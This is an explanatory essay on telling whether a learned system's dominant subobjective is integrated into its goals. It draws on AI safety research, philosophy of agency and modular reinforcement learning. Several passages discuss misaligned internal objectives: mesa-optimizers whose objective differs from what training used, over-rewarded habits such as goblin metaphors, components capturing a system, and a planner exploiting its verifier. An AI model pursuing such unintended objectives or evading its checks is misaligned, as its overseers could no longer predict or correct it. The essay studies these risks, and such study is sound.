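# How to tell whether a dominant subobjective in a learned system is integrated into its goals

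## What it means for one objective to win inside a learned system

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training. Engineers choose an objective function, which scores how well the program does, and a learning algorithm, which adjusts the program's internal numbers (its parameters) to improve the score. Nobody writes the individual parts. A large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, can have many billions of parameters, and any division of labour among them arose through training.

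Training may give a system tendencies towards particular results, such as short answers or agreement with the user. When one tendency regularly prevails over others that conflict with it, its result may be part of what the system as a whole pursues, or the tendency may simply be the strongest. These two cases can look the same from outside, and there seems to be no established test for telling them apart. AI safety researchers have worked on several related problems, though, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

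### How a system comes to have parts with aims

Training usually scores only the whole system's output, but its parts can still pursue conflicting goals. One reason is that large tasks have to be split. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider an agent that builds houses. At some point it will have to work on the stairs, and a part that aims at stairs and has lost all connection with the house is a liability. They therefore want subgoals to "point back" robustly to the main goal, so that the part works on stairs only as part of a house.

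If an agent building a house gave its whole goal to the part that works on stairs, that part would become a second house-builder, and the agent would gain nothing by splitting the task. The part needs a smaller goal that stands in for the full one, but it can then achieve that smaller goal in ways that are bad for the house. Demski and Garrabrant call this family of problems subsystem alignment. They ask how to get a subsystem to actually do a job, rather than just convince the wider system that it is doing it, without giving it the entire goal. They think this may be manageable when designers build the subsystems deliberately, but much less so when a search process such as training produces them by accident.

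Rohin Shah, commenting on abramdemski and Garrabrant's *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), an online post on the same problem, thought its argument assumed too much. When he writes a post, he just aims to write a good one. He mostly doesn't think about how it serves his wider goals, and he doesn't check every word against them. He suggested that his subgoal might have built-in time limits, or that he might evaluate any strategy he hasn't used before against his overall goals. If so, a subgoal can point back to the main goal without being checked against it at every step, as long as it is checked when time runs out or a new strategy comes up.

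Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe a different gap, between a system and the process that trained it. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer, and sometimes it produces a network that is also one, which they call a mesa-optimizer. The network's own objective, the mesa-objective, may differ from the base objective, which is the criterion that training used. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have acquired the objective of reaching doors or of reaching red things, and people may not be able to tell which until it encounters a blue door.

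Hubinger and colleagues warn that a mesa-optimizer is the whole network, not a subagent within it, so their analysis does not directly describe one part of a system beating another. It does help explain why training settles on stand-ins for the base objective. A child who valued only the spread of its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Caring about pain in its own right takes far less computation. Hubinger and colleagues also argue, informally, that training by small improvements will tend to start with the pieces that depend on few others. A system has to learn how its actions affect the stand-in before it can gain anything from learning how the stand-in affects the base objective. If the same holds for the parts of a system, a subobjective's influence would develop early and its link to any wider goal would develop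 later, if at all. This is only an analogy, because the base objective belongs to the training process, not to the system's other parts.

Shard theory, a theory of human values, comes closest to describing a contest among parts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, summarises Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's proposal that human values are "shards", contextually activated influences on decision-making that reinforcement builds up. When someone sees a friend smile, for example, the brain's reward circuitry responds, and the thoughts that led to the moment ("tell a joke", "go and see her") gain weight in similar situations. In fuller statements of the theory, shards do no planning themselves but bid for plans by influencing a shared planner in whatever ways have made their favoured plans more likely in the past. A small child's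 juice shard might bring the taste of juice to mind at an opportune moment. Many shards are inactive most of the time, and they are not little people with private models of the world. The theory does not settle whether artificial networks work like this.

### Component, subobjective, dominant, integrated

These pictures use different words for overlapping things, so it helps to fix some terms. A component is any part of a learned system that an investigator can pick out by its effect on behaviour. It may be a module, a circuit (a group of connected units that does an identifiable job), a direction in the model's activations (a pattern in the numbers it computes as it runs) or a persona (a consistent character the model can take on). A component's subobjective is the outcome or response it pushes the system towards. Neither term implies that the component has desires. A subagent is a component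 that a theorist models as an agent with its own beliefs and preferences. Arbitration is whatever process turns the competing pushes into one action, which is roughly what the planner does in shard theory.

A subobjective is dominant if it usually decides behaviour when it conflicts with the system's other objectives. A tendency that has never faced such a conflict may appear throughout the system's recorded behaviour and still not be dominant, because whether it would prevail is untested. A subobjective is integrated if it serves the system's other goals and they regulate its influence. There are several competing criteria for exactly what this requires, but the rough definition is enough to start with.

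Dominance and integration are independent, so a weak subobjective can be fully integrated and a dominant one may not be. The dominant ones are the difficult cases. Here, "merely dominant" means dominant but not integrated.

### The brief assistant

An assistant might always put brevity first. Whether someone asks it for a recipe or for help with a tax form, it chooses a short answer over a fuller one.

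The assistant's tendency to be brief has two possible explanations. It may depend on the fact that short answers serve the assistant's users, who are busy and read on small screens. Or training may have repeatedly given short answers slightly more credit than they deserved, building a push towards brevity that doesn't depend on any such fact. The two explanations predict the same transcripts as long as the users really are better off with short answers. There may also be no visible struggle, such as answer thrashing, in which a model works out one answer and keeps writing another.

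Hubinger and colleagues give a toy case with the same structure. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that maximizes button presses and an agent that maximizes lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. Watching them longer will not reveal which agent has which goal. To find out, someone has to change the environment, for instance by disconnecting the lamp.

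Two incidents from the spring of 2026 make both halves of the brevity story plausible, though neither is an actual instance of it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line that the company added to its coding assistant's standing instructions on 16 April. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of evaluations later included one on which two models did 3% worse, and Anthropic withdrew the line after four days. So brevity can damage other goals without ordinary testing revealing it, and it did so here even though the limit on final responses allowed exceptions. But this brevity came from a prompt, which an engineer can delete, so the incident is not evidence of how a learned push towards brevity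 works inside a model.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a push that training did create. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for that personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without those words. The metaphors also appeared in conversations that did not use the personality. The second account of the brief assistant requires this kind of over-rewarding. OpenAI reports how often the words appeared but not whether the habit of using them beat other objectives in a conflict, so we can't tell from the report whether that habit was ever dominant.

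### What the verdict changes

If the assistant's brevity is merely dominant, it prevails only while it is stronger than thoroughness. Further training that strengthens thoroughness, or a context that activates it more, should be enough to reverse this. Garrabrant's *Robustness to Scale* (2018) describes the problem more generally, for designs that rely on their subsystems being similarly powerful. If one subsystem suggests plans and another checks them for faults, a suggester that grows stronger relative to the verifier may find plans that exploit the verifier's weaknesses. A system that behaved well before the change would then stop doing so.

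Merely dominant brevity should also persist whatever damage it does, such as when a user needs all eleven steps of a procedure and gets only four. Integrated brevity should persist when the objectives' strengths change, as long as the reasons for it remain, because the other objectives support it. It should give way when those reasons disappear, however strong the habit is.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran something close to this last check, although they were studying goal-directedness in general. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through small grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves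 that were not optimal, 75% went towards the key. The key's pull therefore mostly disappeared once the key served no purpose, so it was plainly not dominant. Some of that pull may also have come from the prompt, which explained what keys and doors were for, and not from any lasting component.

A developer may be able to remove a merely dominant push toward short answers without changing much else. Removing an integrated one should disrupt more, because other behaviour relies on it. Short answers would also still serve the same goals, so they might return by another route. This is the least secure of the predictions, because training could just as well have entangled a merely dominant push with everything around it, and then disruption after removal wouldn't show that the push was integrated.

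### Which goals are the system's own

The descriptions above use the terms "the whole" and "the system's other goals". But if a learned system is nothing more than its components, what could a subobjective serve?

The base objective is a poor definition of the system's goals. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the system's output no longer depends on it once training has finished. Worse, if training rewarded brevity too much, then the base objective included brevity, and the push toward brevity would count as serving the system's goals because of the mistake that made it suspect.

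Inferring a system's goals from its behaviour also fails to distinguish dominance from integration. Hubinger and colleagues define a system's behavioural objective as the one that perfect inference from its behaviour would recover. A subobjective that always wins will show up in any objective inferred this way, so dominance would guarantee integration. Adding up all the components in proportion to their strength has much the same defect.

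As a working definition, a system's goals are the objectives it shows across contexts, excluding the subobjective under examination. For the brief assistant, these might include getting facts right and answering the question the user actually asked, as it does in tasks where length is not an issue. The investigator then judges brevity against those goals. This avoids judging brevity partly against itself, but every verdict depends on which objectives and contexts the investigator includes.

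It also assumes that the system has other objectives stable enough to serve as a standard, which is open to doubt. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, asked to predict the emoji for a tweet, gave inconsistent answers to over half of the questions across five identical runs, while both were highly consistent on mathematical reasoning. This is weak evidence about goals, because several emoji may suit a tweet equally well, so inconsistent choices don't necessarily mean that the model's goals are inconsistent.

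*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) poses the more serious challenge. Earlier work by Mazeika and colleagues claimed that language models have coherent preferences, which become more coherent with scale. Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from that work and wrote each in seven versions, from least to most choiceworthy, keeping 100 of these ladders after an audit. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, using 20 forced choices per pair. A model that prefers A to B should still prefer A when A improves, so its rate of choosing the ladder's outcome should never fall as the version gets better. For GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, only 41.3% of the curves tracking this rate met that condition, and for the smallest model in the family 25.3% did. With reasoning on, the figures were 58.6% and 58.2%. The mid-sized model did best, at 74.3% with reasoning, so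 greater size did not reliably produce greater coherence.

The test is deliberately strict. One lost choice in twenty can fail a whole curve, and a model may firmly prefer accuracy in general but still fail on fine gradations. Still, results like these rule out treating "the system's goals" as a fixed list that an investigator can identify once. An objective can serve as a standard only if the system shows it repeatedly, in the contexts at issue and with the same reasoning settings. Brevity could then be integrated when the assistant answers quick factual questions but merely dominant when it explains a tax form.

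## Choosing a criterion: strength, endorsement or service to the whole

Two investigators could agree about the brief assistant's other goals and still disagree about whether its brevity is integrated, if they use different criteria for integration. Philosophers have long argued about a human version of this question, which is which of a person's motives are the person's own. They usually want to understand when someone is really acting, or when someone deserves praise or blame. Most of the criteria that could apply to learned systems come from their work. AI alignment researchers have since added ideas about subgoals and coalitions of subagents.

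The usual test case is the unwilling addict, whom the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described in a 1971 essay on free will. The addict craves a drug but also wants to stay off it. He hates the craving and fights it but takes the drug anyway, so the craving is plainly dominant. Most people feel that the craving isn't really his, or not in the way that his wish to be rid of it is.

### Strength

A Humean would say that this feeling is misleading. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason only serves the passions. His followers treat desires as forces that push in different directions and together determine what someone does. Sinhababu's version, in *Nietzsche’s Humean (All-Too-Humean!) Theory of Motivation*, is that a person is motivated to do something if and only if they desire some end and believe that doing it would make that end more likely. On this view, judging that an action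 is right can't move anyone without a desire.

The addict's struggle is then a contest between desires, although it doesn't feel like one to him. Sinhababu finds the explanation in Nietzsche's *Daybreak*, which describes self-mastery as one drive complaining about another. A desire directs attention towards its object and any obstacles, but rarely towards itself. Hungry people think about food more than about hunger. So the addict's desire for a decent life makes him notice the craving as an obstacle. The craving then seems to be the only desire involved, and he seems to himself to be judging it from outside. Nietzsche lists six ways of fighting a drive, such as avoiding opportunities to indulge it or indulging it until it becomes disgusting, and none of them consists of reason simply overruling the drive.

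One objection is that treating choice as a battle of forces leaves no clear role for the person who chooses. Sinhababu replies that a person consists partly of desires, so whatever the desires cause, the person causes. In the same way, a clay statue presses down on a scale when its clay does.

This may be a good defence of the Humean theory of action, but it removes the difference between dominance and integration. On this view, all of the addict's desires belong to him equally, and taking the drug is as much his own doing as refusing it would have been. A Humean can recover part of the difference, though, because some desires depend on others. Sinhababu points out that the desire to take an aspirin disappears once someone has taken one, since another aspirin wouldn't be a means to anything they want. The desire not to be in pain persists even when nothing hurts. So one desire may exist only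 because of another, and we can't tell this from its strength.

If "the strongest desire" just means the one that wins, then it is trivial that the strongest desire wins. Strength therefore needs an independent sign, such as how much of someone's attention the desire takes up, but then people could sometimes act against their strongest desire. *How Is Willpower Possible?*, a philosophical paper on self-control, describes willpower as a set of processes that weaken or block a desire while it is active, and proposes that a divided mind can do this even when the wayward desire is stronger. A Humean can answer that some further desire drives the blocking and should be counted in the total. That may be right, but outweighing a desire is different from weakening or blocking it, and an investigator who recorded only the total would miss the difference.

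### Authority and endorsement

The objection about the missing chooser comes from Korsgaard, in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999). She calls the picture of competing forces the Combat Model. She replaces it with a Constitutional Model, which she finds in Plato and Kant, in which appetite makes proposals and reason decides whether to act on them. An action belongs to a person when it comes from this whole arrangement. If it comes from some force working on or in the person, it is closer to an event that happens to them.

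*Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of Korsgaard's later book on the subject, illustrates the idea with a country. If Canada's Minister of Foreign Affairs demands that Iran stop developing its nuclear technology, Canada is demanding it, whereas a Canadian political pundit who makes the same demand is only giving an opinion. This is true even if the pundit has a larger audience, because the minister's authority to speak for Canada comes from how the country is constituted. Commitments can play a similar role in an individual. Moland (2008), in *Commitments of a Divided Self*, gives the example of a teacher who wants to fail a student because the student annoys her. Being a teacher commits her to marking impartially, and on Korsgaard's account this gives her a reason to resist the desire, however strong it is.

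The addict's craving has no such standing, because it moves him without the consent of whatever in him is supposed to decide. Korsgaard can still say that he acts, because she thinks a defective action is still an action, just as a badly built house is still a house unless it fails completely.

To show that people must identify with a principle, Korsgaard imagines someone who wants two incompatible things and has a principle that favours one of them. If this person didn't regard the principle as their own, it would be just a third force that happened to favour one side, and they would be a spectator to the conflict. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* answers that someone could identify in the same way with a higher-order desire, a desire about which desires to act on, so the argument doesn't show that people must identify with a principle.

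Frankfurt uses higher-order desires to explain the unwilling addict, who wants the drug, wants to refrain, and also wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt holds that this last desire makes the desire to refrain the addict's own. He contrasts this addict with a willing one, who has the same craving but is happy with it and would try to restore it if it faded. Neither man could have resisted the drug, but only the willing addict's craving is his own.

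Endorsement in this sense needn't follow a person's better judgement. In another of Frankfurt's examples, which the same critical notice discusses, a mother concludes that she has most reason to give her child up for adoption. When the time comes to sign the papers, she can't do it, and she endorses her desire to keep the child. The decision seems deeply hers, even though she hasn't changed her mind about the reasons. She isn't applying a principle either, since she needn't want other mothers to act on similar desires.

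But a desire about desires is only another desire. The addict could step back from his wish to be clean and ask whether it is really his or just fear of disgrace. To answer, he would need a third-order desire, and he could step back from that too. Frankfurt thought that a person could end the series by committing decisively to one desire, so that no further question about it arises. The critical notice argues that Korsgaard's principles face the same regress, because a person can also step back from a principle. She has replied that the regress ends at principles that anyone must follow to choose at all. The notice allows that she may be right, but argues that she can't assume this in an argument meant to prove that choosing requires principles. Moland also thinks that dividing the self into a part that reflects and a part that holds commitments leads either to a regress or to an implausible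 account of how commitments change.

In practice, people stop reflecting when they have to act, and they act on some motive they haven't yet stepped back from. Where they stop is a weak basis for a criterion, because it could depend on tiredness, on how urgent a motive feels or, in a language model, on how someone phrased the question. Worse, the same push that decides an assistant's answers could also decide what it approves of when it reviews them. The extreme case would be capture, where a dominant component has reshaped the rest of the system until no part opposes it. A captured system would readily endorse that component.

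### Fit with the whole

An account that doesn't depend on reflection avoids the regress. In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) argue that praise and blame for an action depend on how well the beliefs and desires behind it are integrated with the rest of the agent's personality. Integration is a matter of degree, and beliefs and desires are better integrated the deeper they are and the less they conflict with other deep beliefs and desires. Reason has no special status in this account, so an appetite can be as well integrated as a principle.

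*Inverse enkrasia and the real self* calls a theory "anti-reflectivist" if it holds that a person's true values need neither the person's endorsement nor their awareness. The main evidence for such theories is inverse akrasia, in which someone does the right thing for the right reasons while believing that it is wrong. The usual example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes he ought to turn him in. Most readers think Huck's kindness shows what he really cares about, but if his considered judgement were his real self, the kindness would be an alien force that overcame him.

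The unwilling addict's craving is persistent and hard to change, so it may have some depth. But it conflicts with almost everything else he cares about, so taking the drug expresses only a little of who he is. An addict who cared about few other things would have a more integrated craving, even if he also disapproved of it.

This account has the considerable advantage that it could apply to a system that can't describe or evaluate itself. But applying it would first require a definition of depth in a network. Depth might mean how many other behaviours depend on the subobjective, or in how many contexts the subobjective is active. Either would be measurable, but entanglement could make a merely dominant subobjective look deep.

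Counting conflict against integration also causes problems. Brunning (2015), in *Integration, Ambivalence, and Mental Conflict*, criticises the philosophical ideal of a mind without conflict or ambivalence. His target is a claim about how minds ought to be, but the same doubt applies to claims about which desires are a person's own. Consider a doctor who has to choose between staying with a patient and going home to a sick child. Her two deep desires conflict sharply, yet both seem to be entirely hers. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that enough depth makes up for some conflict. It would also help to distinguish desires that compete for the same evening, as the doctor's do, from a craving that an addict wants to be rid of. In an AI assistant, accuracy, speed and completeness compete all the time, so if every such conflict counted against integration, hardly any subobjective would be integrated.

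### Service

A subobjective could also fit the rest of a system by luck. Under the service criterion, it is integrated only if it operates within limits that come from the goals it serves.

*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) describes someone who cares only about baking a chocolate cake. The cake is a terminal goal, which the baker pursues for its own sake. The baker has no cocoa powder, so getting some is an instrumental goal, pursued only as a means to the cake. The baker wouldn't mind if the oven melted after the cake was done, but melting the oven or smashing the eggs to get the cocoa would matter a great deal, because the baker still needs them. Wentworth and Lorell argue that instrumental goals are a different kind of goal from terminal ones because they carry implicit constraints against making other subgoals harder.

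Their second example is a chef who bakes the same cake in a busy restaurant. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so shouldn't waste ingredients or break tools that any likely dish would need. Other chefs will want the eggs, so the chef puts them back where the others expect to find them. Wentworth and Lorell are mainly interested in building AI systems that stay out of the way of people's goals and remain easy to inspect, perhaps by giving the systems no terminal goals. Their argument also suggests how to recognise a subobjective that belongs to a larger project.

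Another sign is that an instrumental goal lapses when it no longer serves its purpose. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of driving to the supermarket for chocolate, which people don't usually do if they know the chocolate is gone.

Some alignment researchers prefer the terms managed and unmanaged agency because they think the difference is one of degree. Suppose a system's goal is to get caffeine and it starts a subprocess to get coffee, but the coffee machine is broken and the system switches to tea. A managed subprocess then stops, while an unmanaged one might keep trying to reach a coffee shop or interfere with making the tea. The system can manage a subprocess by restricting the options the subprocess considers, or by keeping the power to change it or shut it down, but close management may make the subprocess less capable. The system can instead select subprocesses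 that already tend to cooperate and leave them alone. Either approach could produce an integrated subobjective, but only the second would keep it integrated if the controls failed.

The unwilling addict's other goals do not limit his craving. If a patient takes the same drug to relieve pain after an operation and stops when the pain stops, the patient's desire for the drug is integrated, however strong it was in the first week.

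One commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post suspected that subgoals behave well only because a higher goal tends to produce many of them, none important enough to override the others. If that is right, their restraint comes from a balance of strength, and the service criterion reduces to the Humean one. But real limits would still hold if one subgoal became much stronger, while a mere balance would not. Another commenter worried that constraints are usually either too brittle to work or so tight that they paralyse the agent. One author replied that he didn't particularly expect hard constraints, and that the limits could also work as property rights in an internal market. A subgoal could then use up the eggs only if it mattered enough to pay for them.

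A third objection is that a subobjective can obstruct its neighbours for the good of the whole system. A head chef who closes a restaurant for renovation, for example, makes every other chef's subgoal impossible for weeks, but does so for the good of the restaurant. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) draws a relevant distinction, though its subject is how people and groups stay in control of their affairs. A subsystem's goals are vertically aligned if they agree sufficiently with the system's higher-level goals, and horizontally aligned if they agree with the goals of other subsystems. The renovation is vertically but not horizontally aligned, and it would be odd to call it merely dominant. Obstruction is therefore a reason to suspect that a subobjective is merely dominant, but it isn't proof.

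A parent's love for a child is a harder case, because it isn't a means to anything but is about as central to the parent as any motive could be. Means can also become ends, as when someone who first told the truth to keep their friends comes to value honesty for itself. If only instrumental goals could be integrated, a system's most basic goals would never qualify. The service criterion therefore works better if it requires an integrated subobjective only to contribute to a life, or a pattern of activity, that the system's other goals also shape, and to give way when those goals set a limit. The subobjective doesn't have to derive from them. This version is less precise than Wentworth and Lorell's, but it doesn't exclude parental love.

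Training can easily lose the link between a means and its end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which a reward function slightly confuses the two, and optimizing it leads to poor performance on the true reward. The paper is about reward functions, not components inside a network, but an over-rewarded push towards brevity could arise in a similar way if people gave short answers high marks for their clarity and training then reinforced the shortness.

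### Coalition

Service to the whole is hard to judge if a system has no settled higher goal, only several components with competing claims. Ngo (2024), in *Coalitional agency*, treats an agent's goals as subagents that look after their own interests and bargain with each other. One subagent aims to make the others more systematic, but it has to bargain too. A fairly unintelligent subagent can keep a lot of influence if it secured its position early, just as Ngo's childhood goals still affect what he does. A subobjective would count as integrated if it holds its place through a bargain that the other subagents have reason to keep.

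Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, makes a similar contrast in *Hierarchical Agency*. He thinks some people live under an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives, and he would rather have his own desires "trust the whole". Kulveit also argues that being the higher-level agent doesn't depend on relative power. A university's tea appreciation society is a higher-level agent composed of its members, and it needn't be powerful. So a component doesn't become the system just by being the most powerful part of it. An unwilling addict's craving may be stronger than all his other motives combined, but its control over him is still a dictatorship, because those motives lose heavily and get nothing in exchange.

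Ngo calls his proposal speculative and vague, and he raises several of the main objections himself. It requires subagents that understand their own situation, though people still debate whether whole AI systems do. He finds this plausible for high-level subagents, such as those that correspond to broad worldviews, but less plausible for lower-level ones, and a push towards short answers would be at a very low level. The training algorithm may also change a network's goals without the subagents' agreement. Ngo replies that AI systems could eventually influence their own training, for example by selecting the data. It is also unclear what would make the bargains binding. He tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments can hardly expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now.

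Critics of Kulveit's approach doubt that even a human mind is much like a group of agents. An investigator could avoid that dispute by asking only whether each subobjective does better in the combined system than it would alone, regardless of whether any negotiation took place. The welfare gap measures this formally.

### Where the verdicts part

Every criterion except strength counts against the unwilling addict's craving, so that example doesn't help much in choosing among them. The example of the brief assistant is more useful with some detail added. Suppose the assistant mostly answers quick factual questions, and short answers also help it be accurate and keep to the point. When someone shows it a short answer and a fuller one, it says the short one is better. But it still gives only four of a procedure's eleven steps, even when the user has explained that leaving any out would be dangerous.

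| Criterion | The unwilling addict's craving | The assistant's brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | His own, like all his desires | The assistant's own, like every other push in it |
| Authority | Not integrated: it bypasses whatever decides for him | Unknown without evidence about how arbitration works |
| Endorsement | Not integrated: he rejects it | Integrated: the assistant approves of it |
| Fit with the whole | Slightly integrated: persistent, but at odds with most of what he cares about | Largely integrated: at odds with little except completeness |
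| Service | Not integrated: his other goals can't limit it | Not integrated: it persists when it defeats the purpose of the answer |
| Coalition | Not integrated: his other motives lose and get nothing back | Doubtful: accuracy gains on quick questions, but completeness loses and gets nothing back |

Endorsement and service disagree most clearly here. The assistant approves of its brevity, but the user still has only four steps. If over-rewarding produced both the short answers and the preference for them, the approval adds very little evidence of integration. An addict who came to approve of his craving would raise the same doubt, but we could at least examine the history of his approval separately from the craving.

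Brevity scores high on fit because of the mix of questions the assistant receives. If every question called for a long procedure, brevity would constantly conflict with the assistant's other goals and the score would fall, even though nothing inside the assistant had changed. The verdict on whether brevity serves the whole depends on the cases where it no longer serves its purpose, however rare, and a mistaken verdict would do the most harm in those cases.

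So service is probably the best main criterion for predicting how a system will behave when its circumstances change. Coalition is a reasonable substitute where investigators can't identify any higher goals. Authority is better understood as a hypothesis about how a system enforces limits, and endorsement as further evidence, which is stronger when it is partly independent of the component it concerns. Other criteria might suit other purposes. A philosopher asking whether an agent deserves blame, for example, has good reason to care about endorsement or fit, and might not care whether the motive would lapse if conditions changed.

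### What an investigator would measure

Under the strength criterion, an investigator would test for dominance by putting subobjectives in conflict. To avoid circularity, they would also need a measure of strength that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as the size of a component's effect on the model's activations. To test for authority, they would need to look more closely at how the network arbitrates between subobjectives. They would gradually strengthen one subobjective's influence and see whether the outcome changes as soon as that influence exceeds the other's, or whether another part of the network suppresses it depending on the situation.

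The obvious way to measure endorsement is to ask the system about the subobjective in many different phrasings. It may be more informative to see whether the system keeps the subobjective when it could remove it. For example, an assistant that could edit its own standing instructions might preserve or delete a rule about brevity. Service to the whole can be measured even if the system has no opinion about the subobjective. The investigator would count how many other behaviours depend on the subobjective and how often it works against them, and would have to specify in advance which tasks the count covers.

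Testing for service requires changing the purpose that the subobjective is meant to serve. If a user says they are reading on a large screen and have all afternoon, an integrated push for brevity should stop. If a short answer and a well-organised long one would serve the user equally well, either should satisfy the push, as tea satisfies the managed subprocess. The investigator could also strengthen the push and check whether the assistant still gives all the steps when the user needs them.

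To measure a coalition, an investigator compares how well each component's subobjective is met within the system and outside it. The investigator must first attribute preferences to the components, and for a component as simple as a push towards short answers, the preference may be just a word count.

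## Making the criterion formal: arbitration and mutual benefit

To find out whether a component does better inside a system than alone, an investigator has to assign a number to how strongly the component favours each outcome. Sometimes the choice of units for these numbers is enough to determine which component wins.

Suppose an assistant has to choose between two actions, a and b. One of its modules values them at 10 and 9, and another values them at 0 and 3. If the system adds up the values, b wins by 12 to 10. Multiplying the first module's values by ten, which only changes their units, makes the totals 100 and 93, so a wins although neither module's preferences have changed. Any multiplier above three would have the same effect.

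### Winning by scale

This problem is familiar in modular reinforcement learning, where an agent trained through rewards is split into modules that have separate reward functions but share one body. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed the arbitration rule used in the example. Each module learns Q-values, which estimate how much of its own reward will eventually follow from each action. A central arbitrator adds up the modules' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. If the modules only recommended actions, the two in the example would recommend different ones, and the arbitrator would have no information about how slight the first module's preference for a is.

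The result also depends on how each module estimates future outcomes. Under a learning method called Sarsa, a module bases its estimates on how the whole agent actually behaves, and Russell and Zimdars showed that the agent then behaves optimally overall. Under Q-learning, a module's estimates assume that the agent will do whatever is best for that module from then on, and the whole agent does worse. Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021) call this assumption an "illusion of control" in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

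"Optimal" here means earning the highest sum of the modules' rewards. Multiplying one module's rewards by ten changes that sum and makes action a optimal. Summing therefore can't show whether a module's win serves the whole system, because the system's only goal is to maximize the sum.

Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect in a small grid world where a rabbit has to find food and avoid a wolf. One module earned 1 for finding food and lost 0.1 for every other step. The other lost 1 for meeting the wolf and earned 0.1 for every other step. They then multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten to imitate a module written by a different programmer. They judged the agent by a separate score, which gave 1 for a meal, 0.5 for a safe step without food and 0 for meeting the wolf. With the rescaled module, the agent that summed Q-values settled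 at a clearly lower score.

A better rule might ignore units. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, proved that such a rule would have to give up another desirable property. Simpkins and Isbell list the five properties that conflict. The rule should work for any set of modules, and if every module prefers the same action, it should choose that action. Its choice between two actions shouldn't depend on whether a third is available. Changing a module's scale shouldn't affect the choice, and no module should always get its way. With three or more actions, no rule has all five properties. This is a version of Arrow's theorem about voting.

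A natural attempt to satisfy these properties shows how they conflict. Suppose we rescale each module's values so that its best action scores 1 and its worst scores 0. Units no longer matter, and in the example a and b tie, because each is one module's best action and the other's worst. But adding an action c that neither module favours can change the choice between a and b. If both modules value c at 0, the rescaled values of a, b and c become 1, 0.9 and 0 for the first module and 0, 1 and 0 for the second, so b beats a by 1.9 to 1.

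Bhat and colleagues dropped the ban on dictators and argued for a benevolent dictator, a special module that does the choosing. Simpkins and Isbell built this module as an arbitrator whose reward was the separate score for the whole agent. It learned to follow the wolf module when the wolf was close and the food module otherwise. Multiplying the wolf module's rewards by ten no longer lowered the score.

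Gupta and colleagues object that an arbitrator will miss compromises if it hands control to one module at a time. If two modules assign three actions the values (10, 9, 0) and (0, 9, 10), following either module leads to an action worth 0 to the other, although the middle action is worth 9 to both. Their own arbitrator learns how much weight to give each module in each situation, again from a reward for the whole agent.

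Both designs come close to the service criterion, because a module wins when its action serves a goal that the module didn't set. But a programmer wrote that goal. In a trained network, nobody has written a reward for the arbitrator, and whatever part arbitrates may favour one component.

Simple summing can work well if the scales match. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues trained agents to keep four internal quantities, comparable to blood sugar or hydration, near a target level. The quantities ran down steadily, and the agent had to move around a grid to replenish them. One kind of agent had a single network with one combined reward. The other had about the same number of parameters, but used a separate network for each need and summed their Q-values. Halfway through training, the experimenters fixed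 one quantity at four times its target. The single network then lost control of the other three quantities and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady. The modular agent also needed almost no random exploration, perhaps because each module learned from the places the others took it to. The group's longer paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports that separate subagents helped the agent meet its overall needs in a variety of environments.

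In the 2022 experiments, however, all four modules had the same form of reward, the same target and the same starting level, so their units were comparable by design. The results show that competing drives can serve a whole agent without a clever arbitrator, but not what happens when one drive has a larger scale than the rest.

### Letting every component veto

Another way to avoid comparing units is to require that no component ends up worse off. Each component is then compared only with itself, which requires no exchange rate between components.

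*Why Subagents?*, an online post about how to model agents, uses this idea to represent incomplete preferences. Someone might prefer any pizza topping to none, and both pepperoni and mushrooms to either alone, but refuse to swap pepperoni for mushrooms or mushrooms for pepperoni. They aren't indifferent, because an indifferent person would swap freely. A utility function assigns a number to every option and always favours the higher one, so no single utility function can describe these preferences. A committee of two can describe them if one member cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushrooms, and both must consent to any change.

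The post argues that a committee like this can represent any preferences that don't form a cycle. It needs one member for each separate scale on which an option must rank at least as high as the current one before the agent will switch to it. Committees can also represent preferences that depend on history. For example, a financial market may hold different portfolios at the same prices, depending on which traders have become rich.

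In the example of the two modules, a committee would keep whichever of a or b it already had, whatever units the modules used. This avoids the scale problem, but it makes the outcome depend on the starting point.

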